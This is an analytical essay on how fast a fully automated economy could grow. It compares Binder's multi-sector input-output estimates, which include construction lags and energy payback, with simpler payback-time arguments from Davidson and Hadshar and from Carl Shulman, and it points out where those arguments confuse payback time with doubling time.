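Most of the 4.3 years comes from the economy's starting mix of industries. Binder's 71-industry model calculates the quickest route to the fastest-growing mix without letting consumption fall. Machinery and metals can double within months because their present output is small compared with what rapid growth needs. Energy takes longest because it is already a large part of the economy and power stations need a lot of capital. Once the economy reached the fastest-growing mix, it would double every 1.3 years in this scenario, so the starting mix accounts for about three of the 4.3 years.

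Running everything around the clock cuts the first doubling to 2.4 years, and construction lags then bring it back up to about four years. The table shows the effect of a half-year lag on this faster scenario with full reinvestment. The long-run figures use Binder's maximum growth rate of 0.71 in the up-front formula, because lag in the model is a pure delay.

| Doubling of energy output | No lag (years) | Half-year lag (years) | Added by the lag (years) |
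|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.4 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| Second | 1.4 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Long run | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

A six-month lag adds 20 months to the first doubling but less than four months to a doubling in the long run. One reason is that the model starts with an empty pipeline, so no new capital arrives for six months. Another is probably that the economy has to expand in stages. Machine makers need more machines before they can equip the steel mills and construction firms. Those have to expand before they can build many more power stations. Each stage has to wait for the one before, so the lag delays the first doubling several times over.

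As a result, the four years cannot be divided neatly between lag and starting mix. With the right mix and no lag, energy output would double in one year. If today's mix is added first, it accounts for 1.4 more years and the lag for 1.7. If the lag is added first, it adds only 0.3 years to the doubling time under steady growth, and starting from today's mix with an empty pipeline adds the other 2.8. Faster construction would help a great deal at the start, but mainly because the economy would be reorganizing at the same time.

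Converting existing buildings and machines to new uses would save a few months at most, according to Binder. Most of them are already producing things people need, and much of the rest is housing, which is of little use for making steel or electricity. With a half-year lag, reinvesting only half of output lengthens the first doubling only slightly, from 4.1 years to 4.3, because the industries that make capital goods cannot expand fast enough to use much more than that. The second doubling takes 2.3 years.

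Binder also considers an automated sector that starts from nothing and grows alongside the ordinary economy, with no construction lag. If 13 percent of GDP goes into this sector each year, total output doubles in about five years. If only 0.1 percent does, doubling takes about 12 years, because the sector needs seven more doublings to reach the same size and each takes about a year.

The real first doubling could be faster than these estimates because companies would probably move towards automation and capital goods before AI could do every job. The economy might then start with a better mix of capital and more projects already under construction than the model assumes. The doubling could also be slower, because investors might hesitate to put most of the economy's output into new factories, and the first robot construction crews would still be learning how to build them.

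## Estimates for a fully automated economy with both limits counted

After its first few doublings, an automated economy would settle into its fastest-growing mix of industries. Its growth rate would then depend on the payback times and lags of hundreds of goods that are used to make one another. The series *The AI Industrial Explosion* contains the most detailed estimates of that rate. Its first part assumes production methods stay as they were in 2017, the third allows producers to switch to other methods that exist or once existed, and the fourth presents a design for a power system that nobody has built.

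### How the calculation works

Binder divides the US economy into 398 sectors. For each one, government data show what the sector uses up to produce a dollar of output, what capital it holds, and how much of that capital wears out in a year. If nobody consumes anything, all output goes into running inputs, replacements and new capital:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists every sector's yearly output. For each dollar of output, table A gives the running inputs, table D the replacements, and table B the capital. The last term contains g because a sector growing at rate g has to add g times its present capital each year.

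The equation has many solutions, but only one has positive output in every sector. The value of g in that solution is the maximum growth rate. It is an eigenvalue, and 1/g is the whole-system payback time.

The purchases in table A come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, a US statistics agency, which also divides each industry's capital into about 60 types of equipment and structure. Binder adds about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power stations, which companies rely on but do not own, bringing the total capital stock to about $34 trillion. He also adds one sector that makes robots and another that runs data centres. No robot industry of this kind existed in 2017, so its inputs are a blend of 40 percent machinery, 30 percent electronics, 20 percent motor vehicles and 10 percent electrical equipment.

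To account for a lag τ before a good contributes to output, Binder multiplies the good's entries in table B by e^(gτ), as though each plant needed more of it. Because the multiplier depends on g, the computer finds g by repeated guessing, as in the one-sector case.

The base of steel mills and machine shops described earlier grows at 1.11 a year without lags. If its steel sits in unfinished buildings for six months on average, while its machines start work at once, the new rate can be found by hand through repeated guesses. A first guess of 1.11 raises the steel entries by 74 percent, which lowers the growth rate to 0.84. A guess of 0.84 instead raises them by only 52 percent, which gives a rate of 0.90. After a few more rounds the rate settles at 0.887, so the base doubles in a little over nine months instead of seven and a half. If the machines also waited six months, the rate would be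 0.76.

### Growth rates with different lags

The first part of the series uses one lag for structures, which make up about half the capital by value, and another for equipment, meaning everything else. These are effective lags, so a structure lag of six months corresponds to about a year of construction. The table gives growth rates per year for an economy that runs its plants around the clock with realistic downtime, pays for its robots and computers, and reinvests everything.

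| Equipment lag | No structure lag | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 years | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

With a two-year structure lag and no equipment lag, the economy grows at 0.49 a year and doubles in 1.4 years, which is shorter than the lag. If builders spread their spending evenly, a two-year lag means four years of construction. In that time the economy doubles nearly three times, reaching about seven times its initial size.

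We can check the table against the one-sector formula for up-front spending. Starting from a no-lag rate of 0.79, the formula gives 0.59 when everything has a six-month lag, and the table gives 0.58. With a three-month lag, the formula gives 0.67 and the table 0.66. In principle, the 400-sector calculation should reduce to the one-sector formula when all the lags are equal, so the difference of 0.01 probably comes from some detail of the computation. The agreement is good evidence that the arithmetic is right, but it doesn't test whether the data are accurate.

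The formula can also be used with the average lag when different parts of the capital stock have different lags. For example, a two-year lag on half of the capital averages one year overall, and the formula gives a rate of 0.49 for a one-year lag, the same as the table. For every other entry in the table, the average lag gives a rate within about 0.03 of the published one. Averaging works this well because structures and equipment are used to make each other, so a delay to either one delays both.

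An equipment lag slows growth more than a construction lag of the same length. Six months on equipment alone takes 0.15 off the growth rate, and six months on structures alone takes off 0.11. Binder writes that construction lags matter more, which is true only because they are longer.

Robot builders don't exist yet, so their construction lags have to be assumed. Binder expects them to finish a factory in three to six months, but the table also covers much slower construction. On large American projects finished in 2024 and 2025, an average of 14.6 months passed between a piece of work being done and the project being completed. With that structure lag and an equipment lag of 0.1 years, the growth rate would be about 0.56 per year, and the economy would double in 15 months. Another six months of commissioning for every structure would lengthen that to about 16 months. On these estimates,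 an automated economy could double in less than two years even if robots built no faster than people do, provided they kept up the present pace on many more projects at once.

### Adding mining costs, lags and consumption

The series adds these costs one at a time, and each row of the next table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| What the row adds | Rate at present hours | Rate around the clock | Doubling time around the clock |
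|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, everything reinvested | 0.61 | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots at $30,000 each, and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Twice as much capital for mining, oil and gas | 0.51 | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Lags of six months for structures and one month for equipment | 0.45 | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 26 months |

The doubled capital for mining, oil and gas is meant to cover both poorer deposits and replacing fossil fuels with a renewable grid. The doubling is about right for metals. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital stock means mining about as much copper as people have mined in all of history. Binder estimates that the ore would then contain about 0.37 percent copper, compared with 0.5 percent today. In an economy ten times the present size, it would contain about 0.15 percent, and each tonne of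 copper would require more than three times as much mining capital as today. But mining is such a small part of the economy that a twentyfold rise in the capital needed for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would lower the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.75. Builders could also use aluminium instead of copper for most wiring.

For energy, the adjustment is much too small. At projected 2030 costs and without construction lags, the same model gives a growth rate of 0.50 for an economy running on nuclear power and 0.45 for one running on solar power with four hours of battery storage. Both are far below the 0.70 in the table. Adding the table's lags by the averaging method lowers the solar figure to about 0.40, a doubling time of 21 months.

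Four hours of storage would not power a solar economy through the night. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* pointed this out, and Binder agreed that such an economy would need more batteries and that they could be expensive. In his magazine essay, Binder writes that electrification at today's costs would put doubling times closer to two years than one. That estimate is better for any period longer than a few doublings, because the faster figures depend on oil that the growing economy would soon use up.

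Consumption makes the largest difference. The last row again uses the Ramsey model of saving but adds a yearly discount ρ on future wellbeing, which lowers the best growth rate from g/η to (g - ρ)/η. The published figures fit an η of 1.5 and a discount of 10 percent a year. Economists normally use a much lower discount, but a high one might suit people who fear a catastrophe will destroy their savings. With no discount, the growth rate for round-the-clock operation would be 0.39 a year and the doubling time 21 months.

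All of these rates describe what an economy could do with given methods and a given willingness to save. Binder calls them conservative because they leave out new technology, but they are also maximums, because they assume that owners direct investment perfectly and that machines can do every job. None of the rows gives a probability for either condition. When Grilo reposted the interview by Moorhouse in September, he complained that the work shows what is possible, not what is likely. That complaint therefore applies to the slow estimates as much as to the fast ones. The essay responds that the profits would be enormous and that a ban in one place would move the factories to another, but this argument is about incentives and includes no probabilities.

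### What the 2017 tables could miss

Binder tests whether the United States has an unusually favourable mix of production methods by repeating the free-labour calculation for 18 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, using coarser tables with 45 sectors. He sets aside Ireland, where multinationals book profits from production elsewhere, and the United Kingdom, whose capital data look faulty. The remaining growth rates run from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54. The United States is also at 0.54, a little below its 0.61 in the detailed tables, so its methods are typical. However, a German-style economy would take nearly twice as long to double as a French-style one. Binder found no reliable data for China but expects somewhat faster growth there because Chinese industry uses more labour and less capital.

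The American data are also less detailed than they seem. They cover purchases for 398 sectors but capital per dollar of output for only about 70 broader industries, and each sector takes its industry's figure. A chip factory therefore gets the same capital per dollar of output as the rest of its industry, although it is among the most expensive kinds of plant in the world.

In the dispute about chips, Binder (djbinder on the forum) answered that the first part of the series is about how fast an economy could grow if its capital were already suited to growth, not how fast it could grow from today's stock. Such an economy would already have enough chip factories. But he added that he had not looked at chips in detail and might have missed a bottleneck hidden inside a larger sector. The coarse capital data make that more likely. He also accepts that growth could slow sharply if AI workers needed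 a thousand times as much computing as he assumes, although he expects falling costs to solve that problem before long.

The calculation assumes that the United States does not trade with other countries. It models goods that America mostly imports using the production methods of the few American firms that make them, which may not be the methods a growing economy would use. It also measures goods in dollars instead of tonnes, so a dollar of steel in a bridge counts the same as a dollar of steel in a turbine, although one might take far more equipment to make. It is hard to tell whether these errors raise or lower the growth estimate. When Binder merged the American sectors into fewer, larger ones, estimated growth was slightly slower, which suggests that more detailed tables would raise the estimate.

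Some jobs might also resist automation. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This is right if workers can move freely between jobs. Twentyfold growth is a little over four doublings, which would take about five years at a growth rate of 0.59 per year. But if the remaining task needs rare skills, the shortage would come much sooner, because a former truck driver cannot quickly replace a specialist who repairs chip-making machines.

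Binder published this work as forum posts and a magazine essay. There appears to be no peer-reviewed version or published independent rerun of the calculation. The method is old and well understood, so the main risk is error in the hundreds of data choices, such as which existing industries to use to represent robot making.

### Changing the production methods

The assumption that production methods stay fixed most clearly understates growth. Companies chose their present methods when labour was expensive and interest rates were low, but an automated economy would have cheap labour and very high returns on capital. The third part of the series estimates how much faster the economy could grow if producers adapted their methods without inventing anything new.

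It considers four changes. First, firms would stop building offices and buying services that exist only for human staff. Second, AI managers would bring ordinary plants closer to the best ones. In a typical manufacturing industry, the best plants produce about 50 percent more than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder counts only about a third of the productivity differences between plants as closable through better management, research, software and skills. Third, engineers would design cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Fourth, producers would use more robot labour and fewer specialised machines.

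Older production methods offer another way to save capital. The maximum growth rate the US economy could reach with free labour has more than halved since 1947, because manufacturers kept replacing workers with machines. This raised output per worker but also the capital used per unit of output. A 1947 steel mill with a large crew and little equipment could be the better choice once robots make up the crew. Binder takes production tables from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 and has a computer choose the best year's method for each of 97 comparable goods. The methods for making robots and computers always come from 2017.

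The table gives the resulting growth rates, with a separate construction lag for each sector, shortened by as much as Binder expects automation to allow, and with plants running around the clock.

| Production methods | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2017 | 0.68 | 12 months |
| No capital or services for human staff | 0.88 | 9 months |
| The same, plus older methods for goods measured in physical units | 1.12 | 7 months |
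| All four changes to 2017 methods | 1.28 to 1.41 | 6 to 6.5 months |
| Older methods for all 97 goods, plus every change except extra robot labour | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 5 months |

From these results, Binder takes a central range of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. Some rows deserve more confidence than others. An automated factory does not need a payroll department or a canteen, so 0.88 is a reasonable estimate if the underlying tables are sound. The figure of 1.12 adds comparisons in tonnes and kilowatt-hours, which are hard to get badly wrong. The evidence for the remaining rows is weaker, because economists have measured how producers respond to small changes in wages and Binder has to apply their results to a fall of more than 90 percent. In his calculation, half of all sectors cut their machinery per unit of output by more than half, a change that no one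 has observed.

Even less evidence supports the limits on cheaper equipment. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, listed the main parts of each kind of capital good, judged which ones engineers could make lighter, and chose a single number for each. Binder says that no measurements support these numbers. Their effect on the result is fairly small, however. In the row with all four changes, a more cautious setting gives 1.28 instead of 1.41.

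Lags reduce the growth rate by a larger percentage as methods improve. They lower it by 14 percent with 2017 methods, from 0.79 to 0.68, and by 23 percent without the capital for human staff, from 1.15 to 0.88. The multiplier e^(gτ) rises with g, so in the one-sector formula a three-month effective lag lowers a no-lag rate of 0.5 by 11 percent, a rate of 1 by 18 percent and a rate of 2 by 30 percent.

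Using separate lags for each sector makes little difference. It gives 0.68 for 2017 methods, compared with 0.63 in the third part for the simpler method with a structure lag of six months and an equipment lag of 0.1 years. The table in the first part gives 0.66 for the same two lags. The series does not explain the difference between 0.63 and 0.66, but the difference is too small to affect any of the conclusions.

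### A power system that lasts one year

The fourth part of the series examines how short the energy payback time could become with decades of engineering progress. It describes a solar power system in which every part has to last only one year. Crews would unroll a polymer film across the ground, much as farmers lay plastic sheeting, and pin it down with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb sunlight so strongly that a thickness of half a thousandth of a millimeter is enough. Each square meter weighs about 100 grams and delivers 40 watts, averaged over day and night. Iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust, supply power after dark.

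If the power has to travel 1,000 kilometers, building the system takes 0.90 megajoules for each watt it delivers. The system delivers that much energy in 10.4 days. Only about a sixth of the construction energy goes into the panels. Nearly two-thirds goes into cables, converters, pylons and power lines, so better solar cells alone would hardly shorten the payback time.

With a payback of 10.4 days and no delays, the growth rate could not exceed 35 a year. But factories use energy to build the system before it produces any power. Refining copper takes a week, for example, and a field finished at sunset produces no power until morning. The energy-weighted average lag is 2.4 days, which lowers the limit to 29 a year.

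These figures leave out the energy needed to build the factories. In an ordinary economy that would matter little, because the energy used to build a factory is spread over years of production. In Binder's example, an aluminium smelting cell takes 2,630 gigajoules to build, and the aluminium it makes in 16 days takes the same amount of energy to produce. Spread over a year of production, building the cell adds only about 4 percent to the energy needed for the metal. In an economy growing so fast that the average cell is 16 days old, building the cells doubles the energy needed.

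Summed over 36 processes, this effect changes the payback time from a fixed 10.4 days to 10.4 + 154g days, where g is the growth rate per day. The growth rate can't exceed one divided by the payback time, so g is at most 0.054 per day. At that rate, the payback time is almost 19 days, of which factories account for about eight.

| What the limit includes | Maximum growth rate (per year) | Shortest doubling time |
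|---|---|---|
| Energy to build the power system | 35 | 7 days |
| The same, with supply-chain lags | 29 | 9 days |
| Energy to build the power system and its factories | 20 | 13 days |
| The same, with supply-chain lags and time to build the factories | 16 | 16 days |

The calculation puts all the factories next to one another. Transport and waiting between them would add delays, and a few days at each step would exceed the total processing time. Binder tried four designs, with and without storage and long power lines. Even with 12 days of delay at every step, the shortest doubling time stayed at about a month or less.

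AI models did much of the engineering. Claude helped develop the design and estimated the size of the lightest factory that could carry out each process. Binder compared Claude's figures for the ten most important processes with the 2017 tables. Per unit of throughput, most present factories take one to six times as much energy to build as their imagined equivalents, but two take less. Present trucks take 19 times as much, partly because they spend so much time parked.

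Large errors in these figures would change the doubling time less than proportionally. If every factory took four times as much energy to build, the shortest doubling time without lags would rise from 13 days to 21. If the system needed ten times as much of every component, it would rise to about 81 days, still far shorter than the year or so that the 2017 methods allow. A failure of one of the technologies would be harder to make up for. Perovskite cells of this type have reached 28 percent efficiency in laboratories, but no manufacturer makes them at scale. The battery's catalyst must last a year, but researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours.

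Materials could also run short. A system of this design delivering 100 terawatts would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium. The world uses energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts, and growth from there to 100 terawatts would take about six weeks at one doubling every 16 days. Binder suggests extracting iodine from seawater and designing cells without caesium.

The 16-day limit covers only the power system reproducing itself. An economy that ran on this system might double far more slowly, because it would also have to reproduce its vehicles, robots and chip factories. Binder expects mining and smelting to keep pace. He is less sure about complex machinery, which has longer supply chains and is much harder to analyse from basic physics.

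## Where arguments about AI and growth confuse the two

Most published estimates of how fast an automated economy could grow are far simpler than Binder's series. Many divide a machine's cost by its yearly earnings, and others start from how long a factory takes to build. These figures are often reasonable as payback times or build times, but some authors mistakenly treat one of them as a doubling time.

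### Factories that repay their value in two years

Davidson and Hadshar make two estimates in their appendix, one from factories and one from robots. For the factories, they report that US manufacturing added $2.6 billion of value in 2022 using $5.4 billion of physical capital. Both figures must be in trillions, because $5.4 billion would be less than a six-thousandth of the $34 trillion capital stock in Binder's tables. This error doesn't affect the ratio. The printed formula also wrongly divides yearly value added by capital, which would mean that more productive factories take longer to double. Their worked calculation correctly divides capital by value added and gives 2.1 years, from which they infer a doubling time of about two years.

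But 2.1 years is a payback time. If new factories opened as soon as they were paid for, capital with that payback would double in 1.4 years. Elsewhere, the paper gives the current construction time for a factory as one to two years. If construction takes 18 months and spending is spread evenly over it, the doubling time is 1.9 years. The 2.1-year figure is close to this because it omits both the growth from new factories and the wait for them to open, and the two omissions nearly cancel.

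With even spending, the omissions cancel exactly when build time equals payback time. The further apart the two times are, the less reliable the shortcut. This matters for Davidson and Hadshar's next step, which allows for AI making factories more productive. They estimate a twofold gain from better workers and a threefold gain from better-run firms, or sixfold in all. The table shows what such gains would do if factories still took 18 months to build.

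| Productivity gain | Payback (years) | Doubling time with no lag (years) | Doubling time with an 18-month build (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Twofold | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Fourfold | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Sixfold | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.6 |

With construction lag included, a sixfold productivity gain shortens the doubling time only about threefold. Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar figure by judgement, cutting the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They explain in a footnote that six seemed too aggressive because new factories are hard to build quickly. Their conclusion that the doubling time would be roughly a year or less therefore holds, provided the productivity gains are real.

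They also say the two-year figure might be too low because of construction time, but call this a small factor because ambitious factories have been built in under a year. They are right at this payback time, since a one-year build adds about four months to a no-lag doubling time of 17 months.

Wear is a larger omission. Value added includes the output used to replace old capital. If a tenth of the capital wore out each year, the doubling time would be 1.8 years with no construction lag and 2.4 years with an 18-month lag. The authors do acknowledge that they ignore labour costs, which they put at very roughly half the total. They expect round-the-clock operation to more than make up for this.

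Binder's tables give a whole-system payback of 1.6 years with free labour and present working hours, which is reasonably close to Davidson and Hadshar's 2.1 years. The two estimates use different data but share an approach, which Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and another researcher, Constantin Arnscheidt, for suggesting. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the methods had been developed independently.

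In the comments on Davidson and Hadshar's note, one of them wrote that the analysis assumes full reinvestment, and that doublings would take five times as long if people kept consuming 80 percent of output. That is true if there is no construction lag. With an 18-month build, reinvesting a fifth of the surplus instead of all of it lengthens the doubling time from 1.9 years to 7.7, about four times as long.

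### Robots that repay their price in five months

The robot estimate starts with an American manual worker who earns $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in about five months, which Davidson and Hadshar call a doubling time. The formula in their summary table is inverted here too.

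Five months is a financial payback time, like Binder's six weeks. The authors call the calculation too simple and correct it for the cost of new factories, which robot makers now spread over perhaps ten years of production. They are right to make this correction to payback time separately from any delay in construction.

They multiply the factory's share of the cost by the write-off period divided by the doubling time. With a ten-year write-off and a one-year doubling, factory costs rise tenfold. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, the energy part of Binder's series, uses a more exact multiplier, the write-off period times the growth rate g, which gives 6.9. It spreads a machine's cost over the average age of machines in a growing economy, which is 1/g, or about 1.44 doubling times.

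Suppose, as an extreme case, that the entire $100,000 is factory cost. Davidson and Hadshar's rule then gives a doubling time of two years, while the exact multiplier gives 1.4 years if factories open immediately and 1.7 if they take 18 months to build. The result is again close to the published one because two omissions offset each other.

In its other correction, the paper argues that doubling the number of robots in five months would require building factories in weeks, about 50 times faster than today. That argument wrongly treats build time as the minimum doubling time.

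To find the payback a claim requires, the even-spending formula can be rearranged. For a doubling time T and a build time L,

P = L / (2^(L/T) - 1)

The table applies this to a doubling time of five months.

| Time to build a factory | Payback needed to double in five months |
|---|---|
| 18 months | 7 weeks |
| 12 months | 2.8 months |
| 5 months | 5 months |
| 11 days (50 times faster than 18 months) | 7 months |

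With 18-month factories, the robots and factories together would need a payback of about seven weeks. That is demanding, but nobody would have to build a factory in weeks. If the payback really were five months, builders would need to work less than four times as fast as now, rather than 50 times. Even if they worked no faster, the base would double in about eight months.

Rushing could still be expensive, as Davidson and Hadshar say, and a higher cost per factory would lengthen the payback. But much less rushing is necessary than the 50-fold figure implies. Davidson and Hadshar use that figure, along with the factory costs, to raise their estimate to between one and two years. They then halve the estimate, assuming that AI replaces the human thinking that goes into making a robot. They give this method less weight than the one based on factories.

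### Doubling times of hours

The same shortcut causes more trouble in the paper's longer-range forecast that the growth rate will double if robots become twice as easy to make. That would be true if factories also took half as long to build, but making robots easier to make shortens only the physical payback time.

They estimate from past industries that the number of robots will double one to five times for each halving of cost. They also estimate that the Earth has enough sunlight to run 100 trillion humanoid robots, a billion times as many as people have made so far. Applying the cost trend to that expansion, they get doubling times of a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on how fast costs fall.

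In the next table, the payback time starts at one year and falls as fast as they assume. Each factory still takes three months to build, the fast end of Binder's range for robot construction crews.

| Fall in cost | Payback | Doubling time with a three-month build |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 3.7 days | 19 days |
| 1,000-fold | 9 hours | 11 days |
| Billion-fold | 0.03 seconds | 3 days |

A billion-fold fall in cost leads to a doubling time of three days, not a fraction of a second. In the main text, Davidson and Hadshar settle on an eventual doubling time of days or weeks, based on how fast insects and rats multiply. Every row of the table falls within that range, so including the lag removes their most extreme figures without changing their conclusion. They add that another type of capital, such as factories or infrastructure, might improve more slowly than robots and limit overall growth.

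### Solar payback as a speed limit

A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's note thought their estimates were too fast. A self-copying factory that runs on solar power has to gather enough energy to make the panels for its copy. The commenter cited a review that found energy payback times of one to four years for solar panels, and concluded that the factory's doubling time could not be shorter than that. For wind power, the commenter put the minimum at about half a year.

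The argument is partly right, because an own-good payback does limit growth. But the payback limits the growth rate, so the shortest doubling time is 0.69 times the payback time. A payback of one to four years gives a minimum doubling time of 8 months to 2.8 years, and a payback of half a year gives a minimum of about four months.

The commenter's figure would be right for a single factory that stored up the energy for a complete set of panels before installing any. If the factory connected each new panel as soon as it was finished, the new panels would help power production of the rest. With a one-year payback time, the factory would double its number of panels in about eight months.

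Published energy paybacks also tend to be too short for this purpose, because most of them count primary energy. The 1.57-year payback for solar electricity in Binder's tables implies a minimum doubling time of 13 months. So the commenter's limit of at least a year may be about right for present technology, although the reasoning contains two errors, which shift the limit in opposite directions. The commenter also points out that payback studies leave out storage and the factory itself, and estimates that a complete copy would take years.

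The replies questioned how long the payback would stay at a year, but did not question whether payback time equals doubling time. One pointed out that some plants double within days on sunlight alone, so physics does not require a panel's payback to take a year. The original commenter agreed that the payback could probably fall a lot before panels became too flimsy to survive a storm.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* uses the same limit correctly and accounts for delays separately. Its fastest design has no storage or long power lines. Without counting the factories, the payback time for this design is 1.7 days and the average supply-chain delay is 1.8 days. The delay cuts the maximum growth rate from 210 a year to 109, which lengthens the shortest doubling time from 1.2 days to 2.3.

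Another comment under Davidson and Hadshar's note tried to cover the whole industrial system. Its author estimated that industrial equipment takes about 100 megajoules per kilogram to make and handles 1 to 10 watts per kilogram, and concluded that the system could double in several months to a year. Dividing the energy by the power gives a payback time of four months to three years, so the comment's range covers only the faster part. With no construction lag, the doubling time would be between two and a half months and a little over two years. Counting the energy needed to make all the equipment is better than counting only the energy for the panels, but the method assumes that machines are almost never idle and that parts arrive exactly when needed.

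### Shulman's robots and chips

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher whose ideas have influenced much of this debate, has given faster estimates in two interviews. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Patel asked him in 2023 what would happen to the physical economy after AI became superhuman. Shulman began with how quickly machines earn back their purchase price. A computer chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars and does work worth $100 an hour takes a few weeks, and a $50,000 robot that does a few hundred thousand dollars of factory work a year takes a few months.

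When Patel said that this was the financial return, Shulman agreed and said the physical return would diverge from it. He then made the same correction for factories as Davidson and Hadshar, raising capital costs about tenfold for a one-year doubling. He expected mass production, better technology and removing human labour to offset this, and concluded that robots could double in less than a year, and later in months.

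Shulman separates financial payback from physical payback, but his final comparison still sets the robot's cost against the pay of the worker it replaces. If a $50,000 robot did $250,000 of work a year, it would pay for itself in 2.4 months. At the $2.40 an hour that Binder expects once robots are plentiful, payback would take 2.4 years, unless robots also became cheaper. The calculation shows investors would have a strong reason to build robots, but it is much weaker evidence of how fast robots and factories could reproduce each other.

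The calculation also leaves out how long a factory takes to build. Shulman's main claim still holds when construction time is included. With a payback time of 2.4 months, robots and factories would double in less than two months if factories took no time to build, and in just under six months if they took 18 months. To double every three months with 18-month construction, they would need a payback time of about nine days.

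In Shulman's scenario, the first wave of robots avoids much of the construction delay because existing factories are converted to make them. He estimates that the car industry already handles enough material to make a billion human-sized robots a year. Existing plants need new machines but no new foundations, so their lag is shorter. Conversion could speed up the start, but each plant can be converted only once, and he notes that converting American industry in the Second World War took several years.

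In the second interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (2024), Shulman again started with a chip, this time one that costs $30,000 and earns its price in 300 hours of skilled work. He said this suggested a very short doubling time if buyers could keep getting chips at that price, but explained that they could not. TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and about $100 billion of plant and equipment, so paying for a second set of plants within a year would require much higher prices.

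Those two figures give a better estimate than the 300 hours. Even if all revenue went into new plants, payback would take 1.4 years. That implies a doubling time of one year with no lag, or about 19 months if a chip factory takes 682 days to build, the average VerWey found. But much of the revenue pays for materials and wages, so the actual payback time is longer.

Shulman answers that chips are so valuable that buyers could accept a large price rise. This would let chip makers outbid other industries for machines and builders, and for a while the number of chips could grow faster than the rest of the economy. Higher prices would not reduce the machines and concrete needed for each factory. Once chip making became a large part of the economy, its growth would depend on how fast the other industries could expand.

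For energy, he cites solar payback times of about two-thirds of a year in the best locations and notes that fast growth lengthens them, because building the panel factories also takes energy. He then assumes a further tenfold improvement and arrives at a doubling time of about one month. That improvement would cut the payback time to 24 days. Energy could then double in 17 days with no construction lag, in about six weeks if plants took three months to build, and in three months if they took a year. A one-month doubling time is therefore possible only if construction also becomes much faster.

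The tenfold improvement is uncertain. Shulman points out that the price of solar panels has fallen from about $1,800 a watt in the 1950s to about $1, but the energy used to make them has not necessarily fallen as much. At the rate Fraunhofer ISE measured, the energy payback time would fall tenfold only after about 17 more doublings of cumulative production. Panels designed to last a much shorter time, an option Shulman mentions, could reach that reduction sooner.

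Later in the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman treats delay as a separate limit. He says fast growth could fail if some essential process needed a fixed amount of calendar time, such as growing a crystal or cooling metal. Pregnancy and childhood limit human population growth to about 4 percent a year, he says, whereas the population of an animal that lays hundreds of eggs, such as an octopus, could grow by hundreds of percent.

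An octopus population needs short generations as well as many eggs to grow quickly. If every female left 100 daughters and then died, the population would grow 100-fold a year with a one-year generation, but only 26 percent a year with a 20-year generation. Shulman looked for an industrial process with a comparable delay and did not find a good candidate, though he invited suggestions. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that a factory could make up for slow-growing crystals by growing more of them at once. This works if the payback time is short enough to cover the equipment and materials that the unfinished crystals tie up.

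### Binder's separate calculations

Binder's essay distinguishes between the measures. It uses the six-week robot payback time only to argue that machine labour would be cheap, takes the yearly doubling from the production tables, and counts construction lags separately.

The essay's doubling time of 20 months, with half of output reinvested, appears to leave out construction lags, since it is twice the ten months that his series gives for free labour without lags. Lags of six months for structures and one month for equipment would add only about two months.

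Binder writes that a country with a two-year head start would have four times the production of its rival, which is correct once both economies double every year. But he also expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time. A country two years into that first doubling would generate at most about 40 percent more electricity than a rival just starting. The fourfold lead would come only after the leading economy had reorganized and filled its pipeline of new plants.

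### Slow construction as an argument for slow growth

Sceptics sometimes make the opposite mistake and infer a slow doubling time from a long build time, as did the reader who objected that mines take years to open. That reader also asked how anyone would finance new mines if AI pushed interest rates very high. In the comments on Davidson and Hadshar's note, one of them accepted that high rates would raise costs but replied that both of their estimates already allowed for this, though one did so only implicitly.

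That reply is only partly right. The robot estimate includes a higher cost for factories when growth is fast, but it leaves out the cost of waiting for them to open. The factory estimate divides capital by yearly output, so it includes neither cost, apart from whatever interest is already in today's prices. With an 18-month build, including the cost of waiting would make capital about a third more expensive, which lengthens the doubling time from 1.4 years to 1.9.

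If interest rates rise to match the growth rate, a sceptic who cites both long construction times and high interest rates is counting the same objection twice.

80,000 Hours raised a similar doubt about chip factories, which take years to build. Shulman replied that some makers of complex products have grown by 30 to 50 percent a year for many years, and that chip companies limit their expansion because they fear a fall in demand. He also expected AI to remove shortages of skilled staff and keep every part of the supply chain running day and night. Most of this explains why companies could start more factories, but only the round-the-clock work and designs chosen for speed would make each factory open sooner.

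Starting more factories is enough for growth of 50 percent a year. That rate means doubling every 20 months, slightly less than the average time it takes to build a chip factory. But the companies used as examples of such growth bought machines and materials from a much larger economy. Their record shows that one industry can grow this fast, not that all industries could do so together.

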